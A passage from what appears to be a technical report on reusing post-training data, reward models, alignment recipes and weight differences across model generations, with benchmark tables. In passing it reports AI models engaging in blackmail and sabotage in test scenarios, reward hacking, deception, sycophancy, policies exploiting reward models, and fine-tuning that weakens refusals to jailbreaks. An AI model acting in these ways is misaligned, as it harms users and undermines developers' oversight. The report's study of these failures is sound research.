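Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, distinguish two ways data can go stale. Data has specification staleness if the developer has changed its guidelines since collecting it, and capability staleness if a weaker model wrote the responses. They measured the effect of stale data on supervised fine-tuning, which uses one target response per prompt, so their results apply only indirectly to preference pairs.

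Their test used multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one condition, each model was trained to repeat the answer it had given without the suggestion. In the other, it was trained on answers that the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for an earlier study. Across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models' own answers worked better, both for resisting the suggestion and for accuracy on a general knowledge test, except that the two conditions tied on resistance for the smallest model. GPT-3.5-Turbo was weaker than some of these models and came from a different company, so it's unclear how much of the difference was due to age. Fresh data isn't always enough, since DPO on newly generated pairs gave the worst result on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

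A developer can therefore keep old prompts and have the target model write new responses to them. This method requires one new response per prompt and a single pass of fine-tuning, with no new human labels. The method only helps where the model already behaves well when it isn't pressured. If the model's answer to the plain question is wrong or dishonest, the training will make it give that answer more consistently.

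Old prompts can also stop covering how people use a model. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness data consisted of chats without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents. They partly fixed the old prompts by adding tool definitions and more varied instructions, leaving the users' requests unchanged. This produced a small but significant improvement on blackmail and sabotage scenarios, even though the tools were never useful for the requests.

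Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of old responses, since the policy generates new ones during every run. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an otherwise ordinary mixture that included a small share of conversations testing traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better than a model trained from the same starting point with the same compute on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. A developer could train a later model on the same conversations, but Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't test this, and the developer would still have to pay for the rollouts.

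### Reward models and the policies they suit

Reusing a reward model would save the labels and compute needed to train a new one. Whether this works seems to depend heavily on how closely the reward model and the policy are related.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy was Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Policy scores are averages over nine tasks from a general evaluation suite. The policy started at 54.1, a version trained with DPO scored 60.3, and the best PPO run scored higher still. Among well-matched reward models, quality made little difference, as those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the RewardBench 2 test produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

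Performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Using a different starting model caused the larger drop. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix this. These results measure general performance, so they don't show whether a mismatched reward model would also fail to train a policy to be honest or safe.

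The mismatch in these experiments was small compared with the mismatch between generations. Some of the unsuitable reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares its base model with Tülu 3 and differs only in post-training. A reward model from an earlier generation would have a different base model, so it might well do worse.

Malik and colleagues also included only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns each a number. A reward model learns what those particular numbers mean. If one tokenizer treats "percentage" as a single token and another splits it in two, the old reward model can't use the new policy's tokens directly. The training software has to convert them back into text, split that text again with the old tokenizer, and translate the special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. A developer that changes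 its tokenizer along with its base model can still reuse an old reward model this way, but the conversion is complicated.

An earlier success with reuse fits this pattern. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgments in one language and used them to improve summaries and dialogue in others. Human judges preferred the improved outputs to the unaligned model's in up to about 70% of comparisons. Sometimes a reward model from another language worked better than one from the same language, perhaps because the policy had fewer opportunities to exploit quirks in the reward model's scoring. But the reward models and policies started from the same multilingual base model.

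Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe for a good reward model rather than the finished model. A developer could do this by training a new reward model on the old labels, starting from a small model of the new generation. With 300,000 pairs of 1,000-token responses and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, training would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 0.1% of the example reinforcement learning run on the 800-billion-parameter model.

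Preference data and reward models can become outdated, however. Wu and colleagues note that developers should ideally collect new preference data periodically, because policies learn to exploit reward models. A change in how people use the model can also make old judgments unreliable. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing preference model to select training examples for agents, the preference model did worse than a language model prompted to act as a judge. They think it had not learned what good behaviour looks like in that setting.

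A reward model that is poorly suited to PPO may still be useful for ranking finished responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses to each prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and how closely a reward model was related to the policy mattered much less than in PPO. A developer could use an old reward model this way to select fine-tuning data, provided it still scores the relevant behaviour accurately.

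### Moving a training recipe to a larger model

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether recipes that work on small models also work on larger ones. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing results as they went. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU and could not use data from stronger models.

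For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried one leading method per failure on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.

Each larger model needed separate training and usually new data. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, reports that 74% of the methods used the target model's own responses. One recipe for reducing deception, proposed by a human researcher, starts by asking the model neutral factual questions and keeping those it consistently answers correctly. It then adds pressure, such as a claim that everyone agrees on a false answer, and trains the model to stick to its earlier answer. A developer can use this procedure on any model but has to repeat all of it for each one.

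Reusing a recipe therefore avoids a new search on the large model, but the large model still has to be trained. Suppose a search on a small model takes 150 trials of half a GPU-hour each, or 75 GPU-hours. The same search on a model 100 times larger would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, or $15,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Searching on the small model and training the large one once with the best recipe would cost about $150 for the search and $100 for the final run. This assumes that the recipe still works on a model 100 times larger, while Chen and colleagues tested only a 4.7-fold increase.

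The search also takes researchers' time. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 per hour on each automated researcher and paid people $150 per hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 before GPU time, less than one person working for eight hours. They asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

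This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea once. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and noise alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was.

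The supposedly unseen benchmark was also not a fully independent test for the larger models, because Chen and colleagues chose which methods to try on them partly by the methods' scores on that benchmark. Better evidence comes from Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri results to choose the methods, and those results improved for almost every failure on both the original and the larger models.

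The methods also made instruction following worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged capabilities, but their tests were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using such a recipe early in the training of a new model.

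A team that reuses a published recipe doesn't have to invent the method, but may still need to do a lot of experimental work to adapt it to a new model. Google DeepMind adapted the methods of Li, Kutasov and their colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on synthetic chats improved results on all of its alignment tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them, but only after many weeks of work in which it often caused severe losses of capability. In one early attempt at fine-tuning, examples of a model asking for clarification taught Gemini to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

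Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, with improvements each time. They say they have no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale. Anthropic was also improving other parts of its training, so it's hard to know how much the reused techniques contributed.

A developer could also have an existing model search for a new recipe by testing candidates on its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The dataset that produced this score had only about 2,400 examples, whereas Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. However,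 the checkpoint had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. If this approach proves reliable, developers will have less reason to reuse old recipes to save researchers' time, but every attempt on the new model will still require a training run.

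## Adding an old model's weight change to a new model

A developer who reuses data, reward models or recipes still has to run post-training on the new model. If the old and new base models are similar enough, the developer may be able to skip that run by taking the change that post-training made to the old model's weights and adding it to the new model's.

### Subtracting and adding weights

The developer first subtracts the old base model's weights from the old fine-tuned model's weights. The result is the diff vector, Δ. The developer then adds it to the new base model:

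Δ = θ_old, tuned − θ_old, base

θ_new, tuned ≈ θ_new, base + Δ

Adding an old model's weight change to a new model takes one subtraction and one addition per weight. For a model with N weights, that is about 2N operations, as many as generating one token. The developer doesn't need the old training data. But every weight must have a counterpart in the other model, so both models need the same architecture and tokenizer.

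*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) states the assumption behind the second line, that fine-tuning two versions of a model on the same or similar data changes their weights in nearly the same way.

For example, suppose part of a network has two units, one that responds to signs that a user has made a mistake and one that responds to signs that a user wants praise. (Units in real networks rarely have such clear roles.) In the old base model, their outputs have weights of 0.50 and 0.20. Post-training changes these to 0.80 and 0.10, so the diff vector is (+0.30, −0.10). If the new base model has weights of 0.55 and 0.18, adding the diff vector gives 0.85 and 0.08. This is a good approximation if post-training the new model directly would have given 0.83 and 0.09.

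Now suppose the new base model learned the same two units in the opposite order, with praise first at 0.18 and mistakes second at 0.55. It behaves exactly as before, because the order of the units doesn't affect the output. But adding the diff vector gives 0.48 for praise and 0.45 for mistakes. This makes the model more sycophantic, the opposite of what post-training did to the old one.

### Results on Llama

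Lin and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They subtracted the weights of the Llama 3.0 base model from those of Llama 3.0 Instruct, which Meta had post-trained, and added the difference to the weights of the Llama 3.1 base model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 change | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.0 Instruct |
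|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |

On IFEval, the new model went from mostly failing to follow instructions to following them slightly better than Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. But IFEval only covers instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format, so it doesn't measure honesty or harmlessness.

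On the other five benchmarks, the result is within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct, so the transfer roughly recreated the old post-trained model. This is less surprising given that adding the old post-training change to the new base gives the same weights as adding the change between the two base models to the old post-trained model. The two base models also had similar scores, so the new one had little to contribute on these tests.

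The poor result on MATH seems to come from the old post-training rather than the new base model. When Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3.1 change to the Llama 3.0 base, its MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7, far above the 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct. Meta had improved its post-training between the two versions, and a developer who reuses an old diff vector misses such improvements. The same should apply to behaviour. If the old model still flattered users in some situations, reusing its diff vector offers no obvious way to fix that.

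Lin and colleagues also transferred weight changes that included preference training and reinforcement learning. They used Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 and has a released version for each training stage. Adding the change from supervised fine-tuning alone to the Llama 3.0 base gave 69.1 on IFEval and 71.8 on GSM8K. The change up to and including DPO gave 82.9 and 81.1, and the change from the whole process, with reinforcement learning included, gave 82.4 and 85.1. So the effects of the later stages transferred too, at least on these benchmarks.

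The method also works on a larger model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, made the same transfer from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the resulting model averaged about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance. The exception was again MATH, where it scored 49.8, compared with 66.2 for Llama 3.1 Instruct and 50.0 for Llama 3.0 Instruct. Cao and colleagues also multiplied the diff vector by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 before adding it. Performance changed little and mostly peaked near a factor of 1, so a developer may not need to tune the factor.

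Their measurements only partly support the assumption of equal changes. The diff vectors of Llama 3.0 Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct pointed in noticeably similar directions, which Cao and colleagues attribute to shared post-training data. But the diff vector of Llama 3.1 Instruct was almost perpendicular to that of a version of the same base model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Two post-training runs can therefore change one base model in unrelated ways. The method doesn't strictly need the two changes to be equal, but the old change must still work on the new base.

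### Updating a specialised model

A diff vector can also start from a model that has already had general post-training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 to 17,000 examples in each of three languages and added each weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the models on a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Language | Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.1 Instruct + 3.0 language change |
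|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The transfer raised Llama 3.1 Instruct's score by 15.5 points in Turkish and 4.7 in Malagasy. But in Turkish the resulting model only matched the old fine-tuned model, so upgrading brought no benefit on this test. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the old fine-tuned model, and the transfer made it slightly worse. A developer should check whether the new model still needs the old training before adding it.

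Cao and colleagues tried the opposite order. They continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base model on material it had not seen, then added the diff vector of Llama 3.1 Instruct to restore the post-training. Both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the new material correctly, while the ordinary Instruct models answered none. However, the smaller model's score on a test of tool use fell from 67.9 to 56.5. This procedure suits a developer who keeps an old base model and trains it further, because the new model starts from the old one's weights.

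### How close the base models have to be

To find out when the method fails, Lin and colleagues used checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its pretraining had a long first stage on general web text and a short second stage on higher-quality text with more science and mathematics. They took three checkpoints from the first stage and two from the second, and fine-tuned each as a separate base model on the same 220,000 mathematics examples. They then added the weight change from each checkpoint's fine-tuning to the other checkpoints.

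The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the two second-stage checkpoints.

| Source of the change | Added to the middle of stage 2 | Added to the end of stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No change added | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1, 929,000 steps | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Middle of stage 2 | – | 77.1 |
| End of stage 2 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning instead | 75.7 | 75.5 |

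Adding a weight change from a nearby checkpoint worked about as well as direct fine-tuning. The 1.6-point difference between 77.1 and 75.5 is about 20 test questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Adding a weight change from an early checkpoint cut the later model's accuracy by more than half, even though the same change had improved the checkpoint it came from.

Lin and colleagues explain this pattern by linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if every model on the straight line between them also has a low loss, where the models on that line have weights

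(1 − *a*) θ_A + *a* θ_B, for *a* between 0 and 1.

The two-unit example shows how this can fail. The new base model and its reordered copy behave identically, but in the model halfway between them, both output weights are 0.365 and each unit responds to a blend of mistakes and praise, so the model can't treat the two differently. When models are linearly connected, weights in the same position are more likely to have similar functions, so a change that helps one model is more likely to help the other.

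The OLMo evidence for this explanation is indirect, because it shows which transfers worked but doesn't include measurements of loss along each line. Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, measured loss along such lines for versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They made a smaller model by removing about half of the base model's layers, trained it to imitate the full model, and added the resulting weight change to small models made from three post-trained versions. On mathematics, this worked about as well as training each small model separately. Loss stayed low along the lines connecting the base and post-trained models, both before and after this training. But all of these models came from one base, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a new generation.

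Lin and colleagues also conclude that stronger models make better use of transferred changes. But it is hard to tell from their checkpoints whether strength or closeness explains the result, because the two strongest were only 6,000 steps apart, while the three weaker ones were at least 300,000 steps apart.

All of these checkpoints came from one training run, with the same starting values and architecture, yet the method still failed between some of them. This is the more worrying result for a developer planning a new generation, because a base model trained from new random values would normally be much further from the old model.

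### A starting point for further training

A transferred change can still reduce the training needed when it isn't good enough on its own. Lin and colleagues added the changes to the OLMo checkpoints and then fine-tuned the results on the same mathematics data. This usually gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning the checkpoint directly, and accuracy rose faster. The final checkpoint that had fallen to 19.6 on GSM8K reached 78.6 after fine-tuning, compared with 75.5 for direct fine-tuning.

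Part of this advantage may come from extra training. Each fine-tuning run went through the data about once, so a model that started with a transferred change had benefited from the data twice, once through the old model's training and once through its own. The comparison doesn't show whether the transferred change is better than a second pass over the data. But a developer who has already fine-tuned the old model gets the benefit of the first pass without more training.

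The developer can repeat this with each new model by adding the latest diff vector, fine-tuning, and computing a new diff vector for the next release. On the end-of-stage-1 checkpoint, this repeated process raised GSM8K accuracy to 67.0, compared with 62.7 from reusing only the previous checkpoint's own diff vector and 60.4 from direct fine-tuning. On the two later checkpoints, the two reuse methods gave almost the same results.

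These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which is already cheap. Shortening reinforcement learning would save more, because each skipped step also saves the cost of its rollouts. If a transferred change halved the 400 steps in the earlier example, it would save about $75,000 on the 800-billion-parameter model. But Lin and colleagues didn't test whether a transferred change shortens reinforcement learning, and the method would require an existing source model with the same architecture.

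### Reordering the units

If two models have the same architecture but learned their units in different orders, a developer can try to match the units before adding the change. In the two-unit example, swapping the entries of the diff vector gives (−0.10, +0.30). Adding this to the reordered model gives 0.08 for praise and 0.85 for mistakes, as intended. Researchers call this matching re-basin because it aims to move one model into the same low-loss region, or basin, as the other.

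Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, adapted it to transformers, the architecture that nearly all large language models use. Transformers have attention heads, separate groups of units that each relate tokens differently, and mixing units from different heads would break the model. The method therefore matches whole heads first, comparing them by quantities that don't depend on the order of their units. It then matches units within each pair of heads, and keeps the order of units the same in both inputs to each addition in the network. Finally, it applies the reordering to the diff vector. The method needs no data, and the developer can reuse one matching for any number of diff vectors.

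Rinaldi and colleagues tested reordering on two versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding the weight change without reordering reduced accuracy at recognising house numbers by 22 points, while adding the reordered change raised it from 46.0% to 49.6%. On satellite images, the reordered change raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.0%. Reordering prevented the damage, but it transferred only a small part of what the old models had learned, since they scored well above 95% on both tasks after fine-tuning.

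The reordered change worked better than the original after a little further training, which used ten labelled examples per class to adjust the strength of the change in each layer. The reordered change improved house-number recognition by 10.5 points, while the original still reduced it by 16.0.

One likely reason for the small gains is that separately trained models differ in more than the order of their units. One model might represent mistakes and praise with two separate units, while another represents each as a combination of both units, so reordering the units can't make the two models match.

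### Models with different widths

Reordering also can't help when the new model has more units per layer than the old one. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, deal with this by translating the change between the two models' internal coordinates. In plain gradient descent, each step changes a layer's weights by

−η *g*ᵀ*x*,

where *x* is the layer's input, *g* is the gradient (how the loss would change if the layer's output changed) and η is the learning rate. The total change is a sum of such products, so it depends on how the model represents both the layer's inputs and the useful changes to its outputs. Son and colleagues translate both:

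1. Run a small set of examples, typically 100, through both base models, and record each layer's inputs and gradients.
2. For each pair of layers, find the rotation *R*_in that brings the old model's inputs closest to the new model's. If the new model is wider, the rotation places the old coordinates inside the larger space without changing lengths or angles.
3. Find a second rotation, *R*_out, in the same way from the gradients.
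4. Add *R*_outᵀ Δ *R*_in to the new layer's weights.

For example, if the old layer is a 768 × 768 matrix and the new one is 1,024 × 1,024, both rotations are 768 × 1,024 matrices, and the translated change is 1,024 × 1,024, the same size as the new layer. If the new model also has more layers, each new layer gets the change from the old layer at about the same relative depth.

Son and colleagues estimate that running the examples takes 12P operations, where P is the number of parameters, compared with 32,000P for 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. This probably overstates the difference, because the fine-tuning estimate includes 10P per step for the optimiser, which updates the weights once per batch rather than once per token. Without the optimiser, fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as many operations as running the examples, instead of 2,700 times. Calculating and applying the rotations takes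 additional computation. With five examples per class, translation raised one image model's average accuracy to 78.5%, compared with 67.2% for a single step of fine-tuning on the same examples.

The main results, using 100 examples, are averages over eight image classification tasks.

| Transfer | New model before | After translation | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a wider model | 57.7 | 76.5 | 92.9 |
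| To a wider and deeper model | 73.0 | 83.2 | 94.7 |

(The paper gives 70.3 as the starting average for the wider and deeper model, but the eight scores it lists average 73.0.) Translation achieved about half of the gain from direct fine-tuning. Filling the missing entries with zeros reduced accuracy for the wider model and barely changed it for the wider and deeper one.

The best result required both rotations. Between two models of the same size, the input rotation alone gave 61.2%, slightly below the new model's original 62.2%. The output rotation alone gave 70.5%, and both together gave 79.7%. Two earlier methods use only part of this information. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes matching the models' internal activations, which gave 69.0% in the same comparison. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained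 Models* (2025) uses the new model's gradients to filter out parts of the change that would probably hurt it, but this only works if the two models have the same shape.

The evidence on language is much weaker. Son and colleagues transferred weight changes from T5-3B, a text model with about 3 billion parameters, to T5-Large, which has about 770 million. A developer with a larger new model needs the reverse. They used only the encoder, the part that reads text, and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. With 200 examples, average accuracy rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, compared with 86.8% for fine-tuning on all the data.

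Neither re-basin nor coordinate alignment is ready for moving alignment training to a much larger language model. Re-basin requires both models to have the same architecture. Coordinate alignment can in principle handle a larger model, but its tests covered only classification, not writing responses, and used models hundreds of times smaller than today's largest. Son and colleagues say that models with different tokenizers or substantially different architectures may need a more general method. Even if coordinate alignment matched its test success rate on a large language model, that might not be enough. If direct training would raise the share of unsolved tasks where a model admits failure from 20% to 90%, achieving half of that gain would raise it only to 55%.

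The developer would also have to choose a loss for calculating the gradients. This is harder for good conduct over a long conversation than for classification, because there is no single correct answer. The loss on a set of well-written responses might work, though it could miss behaviour that only reinforcement learning had taught. Methods that use the old model's output probabilities avoid having to match weights.

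### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Most of these experiments measured only capabilities and instruction following. Lin and colleagues didn't test refusals, honesty or resistance to jailbreaks, and neither did Cao and colleagues in their main comparisons. Son and colleagues warn that a weight change can carry over biases and unsafe behaviour, and recommend that developers test the result as carefully as any fine-tuned model.

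An early study, *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023), did measure harmful output. The researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on Traditional Chinese text, then added the weight difference between Meta's English-focused chat model and the original base. On Chinese versions of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples instead lowered it to 0.09. The chat model itself scored 0.11 after the same Chinese pretraining, so adding the weight change afterwards worked better than trying to preserve it through further pretraining.

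This is encouraging evidence that a diff vector can carry some safety behaviour into another language. But the new base model was the old one with further training. Also, an automatic score for toxic wording can't detect a polite answer to a dangerous question or a false claim that a task is finished.

Adding a diff vector can also make the new model less safe. Fine-tuning an aligned model for a specialised field can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. If a developer computes a diff vector from such a model and adds it to a new aligned model, the new model's refusals may weaken too. Lin and colleagues' language experiments used this kind of transfer, so a developer who copied them would need to check whether the new model still refuses harmful requests.

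Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a way to repair this damage in versions of Llama 2 Chat and Gemma 2 that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, compares the original aligned model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. It then slightly changes the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen this direction. The change is limited to the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful requests, so it should have little effect on harmless ones.

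The finance version of Gemma 2 improved the most. The share of harmful finance requests that succeeded fell from 72% to 7%, and the success rate of one automated jailbreak method fell from 66% to 1%. The finance version of Llama 2 improved much less. Its share of harmful finance requests that succeeded fell from 8.5% to 7.1%, and two of the attacks worked as often as before. The false refusal rate on 1,000 harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in any model. Chhabra and colleagues had to adjust the method's settings for each model, and they expect that attackers could find ways around the repair.

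They also found that the original model's refusal direction worked better than the one they extracted from the fine-tuned model. When they applied a simpler version of the method to the medical Llama 2, the original direction reduced the same jailbreak's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's own direction reduced it only to 25%. A developer could therefore keep the direction from an aligned model and use it to repair later fine-tuned versions. However, all of these versions shared a base model. In a new generation, the old direction would probably correspond to the wrong combination of units, and the developer couldn't extract a reliable replacement until the new model had learned to refuse.

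## Guiding a large model with a small aligned one as it generates text

Two language models with different weights can still produce the same kind of output, a probability for each possible next token. A developer can therefore measure how post-training changed a small model's probabilities and apply the same change to a large base model's probabilities as it generates text. The large model needs no further training.

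### Recovering a reward from two models

The method starts from the earlier formula for the policy that exactly maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, now with its constant written out:

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*).

Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt *x* add up to 1. Dividing both sides by π_ref and taking logarithms gives

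log [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*)/β − log Z(*x*).

The left side is the log-ratio, which is the log-probability of a response after training minus its log-probability before. It equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. Subtracting the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant. Anyone who has the model from before and after training can therefore calculate the difference in reward between the two responses without having the reward model.

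In the percentage example with β = 1, training moved response B, the correction, from 50% to 88% and response A from 50% to 12%. The log-ratios are log(0.88/0.5) = 0.57 and log(0.12/0.5) = −1.43. They differ by 2, which is the original gap in reward. DPO uses the same identity, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

The identity is only approximate for real training runs, because it describes a policy at the exact optimum and developers stop training well before that. Some developers use no KL penalty. The exact optimum would then put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the log-ratio mostly reflects when the run stopped. The "before" model is also usually the base model, while the KL penalty is normally measured against the supervised fine-tuned model, so the log-ratio includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

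Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its own log-ratio with β = 1. This makes the identity true by definition, but the reward is then whatever the training taught, including any flattery or evasiveness the developer didn't want.

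### Steering a large base model

Once the log-ratio stands in for the reward, the developer can put it back into the formula with a large base model as the reference:

π_combined(*y*|*x*) ∝ π_large(*y*|*x*) · π_small, after(*y*|*x*) / π_small, before(*y*|*x*).

There are too many possible responses to add up all their probabilities, so the software applies the formula to one token at a time and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose the response to the percentage question can begin with one of three words.

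| First word | Large base model | Small model before | Small model after | After ÷ before | Large model × ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| "Let's" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| "Actually" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The large model was most likely to confirm the wrong answer and is now most likely to correct it. If post-training did not change the small model's odds between two tokens, the large model's odds between them stay the same, so the combination can keep what the large model learned in pretraining. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small post-trained model answers with a place rather than a year, but names the wrong city. The large base model assigns a higher probability to the right city but doesn't reliably answer the question, and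 combining the two models produces the right city.

Working token by token adds another approximation. An exact method would account for how good the rest of the response is likely to be if the large model continues after each token, but the small model's ratio reflects how the small model would have continued.

As with rerunning old training, the result depends on the large model's initial preferences. If it favours response A by 20 to 1, as in the earlier example, B would again reach a probability of only 27%. A developer can compensate by multiplying the log-ratio by a strength α, and α = 2.5 would raise B to 88%. But the same α has to suit all prompts, and a value that fixes one behaviour may exaggerate another.

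### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues called the method emulated fine-tuning and used it partly to find out what model size contributes at each phase of training. They tested three model families, with small models of about 7 billion parameters and large ones of 65 to 180 billion, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Steering a large base model with a small pair gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that comes from replacing the small post-trained model with the large one. Helpfulness improved less. It improved more with the opposite combination, a small base model steered by a large pair, so steering with a small pair seems to reproduce only part of what post-training does to a large model.

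The factual scores are noisy. Mitchell and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of whether each of 100 responses contained an error with those of human annotators. The two agreed only 61% of the time, though GPT-4 was usually right in the disagreements they checked.

They also trained two small models with DPO, one only for helpfulness and one only for harmlessness, and mixed their log-ratios in different proportions to adjust the balance between the two qualities during generation. Steering a 70-billion-parameter base model with the mixture gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than steering the small base model with it.

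*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops the same method under the name proxy-tuning and tests it on standard benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models were used to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model.

| Test | 70B base | 70B base + 7B pair | 70B chat | 7B chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen: toxic responses, % (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
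| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers, % | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple choice, % correct | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| AlpacaFarm: instructions, % wins | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics, % correct | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |

On average, the small pair closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and the large chat model, but only about half of it on mathematics.

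The safety results are good, but they mostly show that the large model took on the small model's behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter chat model already produced no toxic responses on its own, so a developer would use this method to gain the large model's other abilities. ToxiGen is also a narrow test, since it checks only whether a model given a list of hateful statements adds another.

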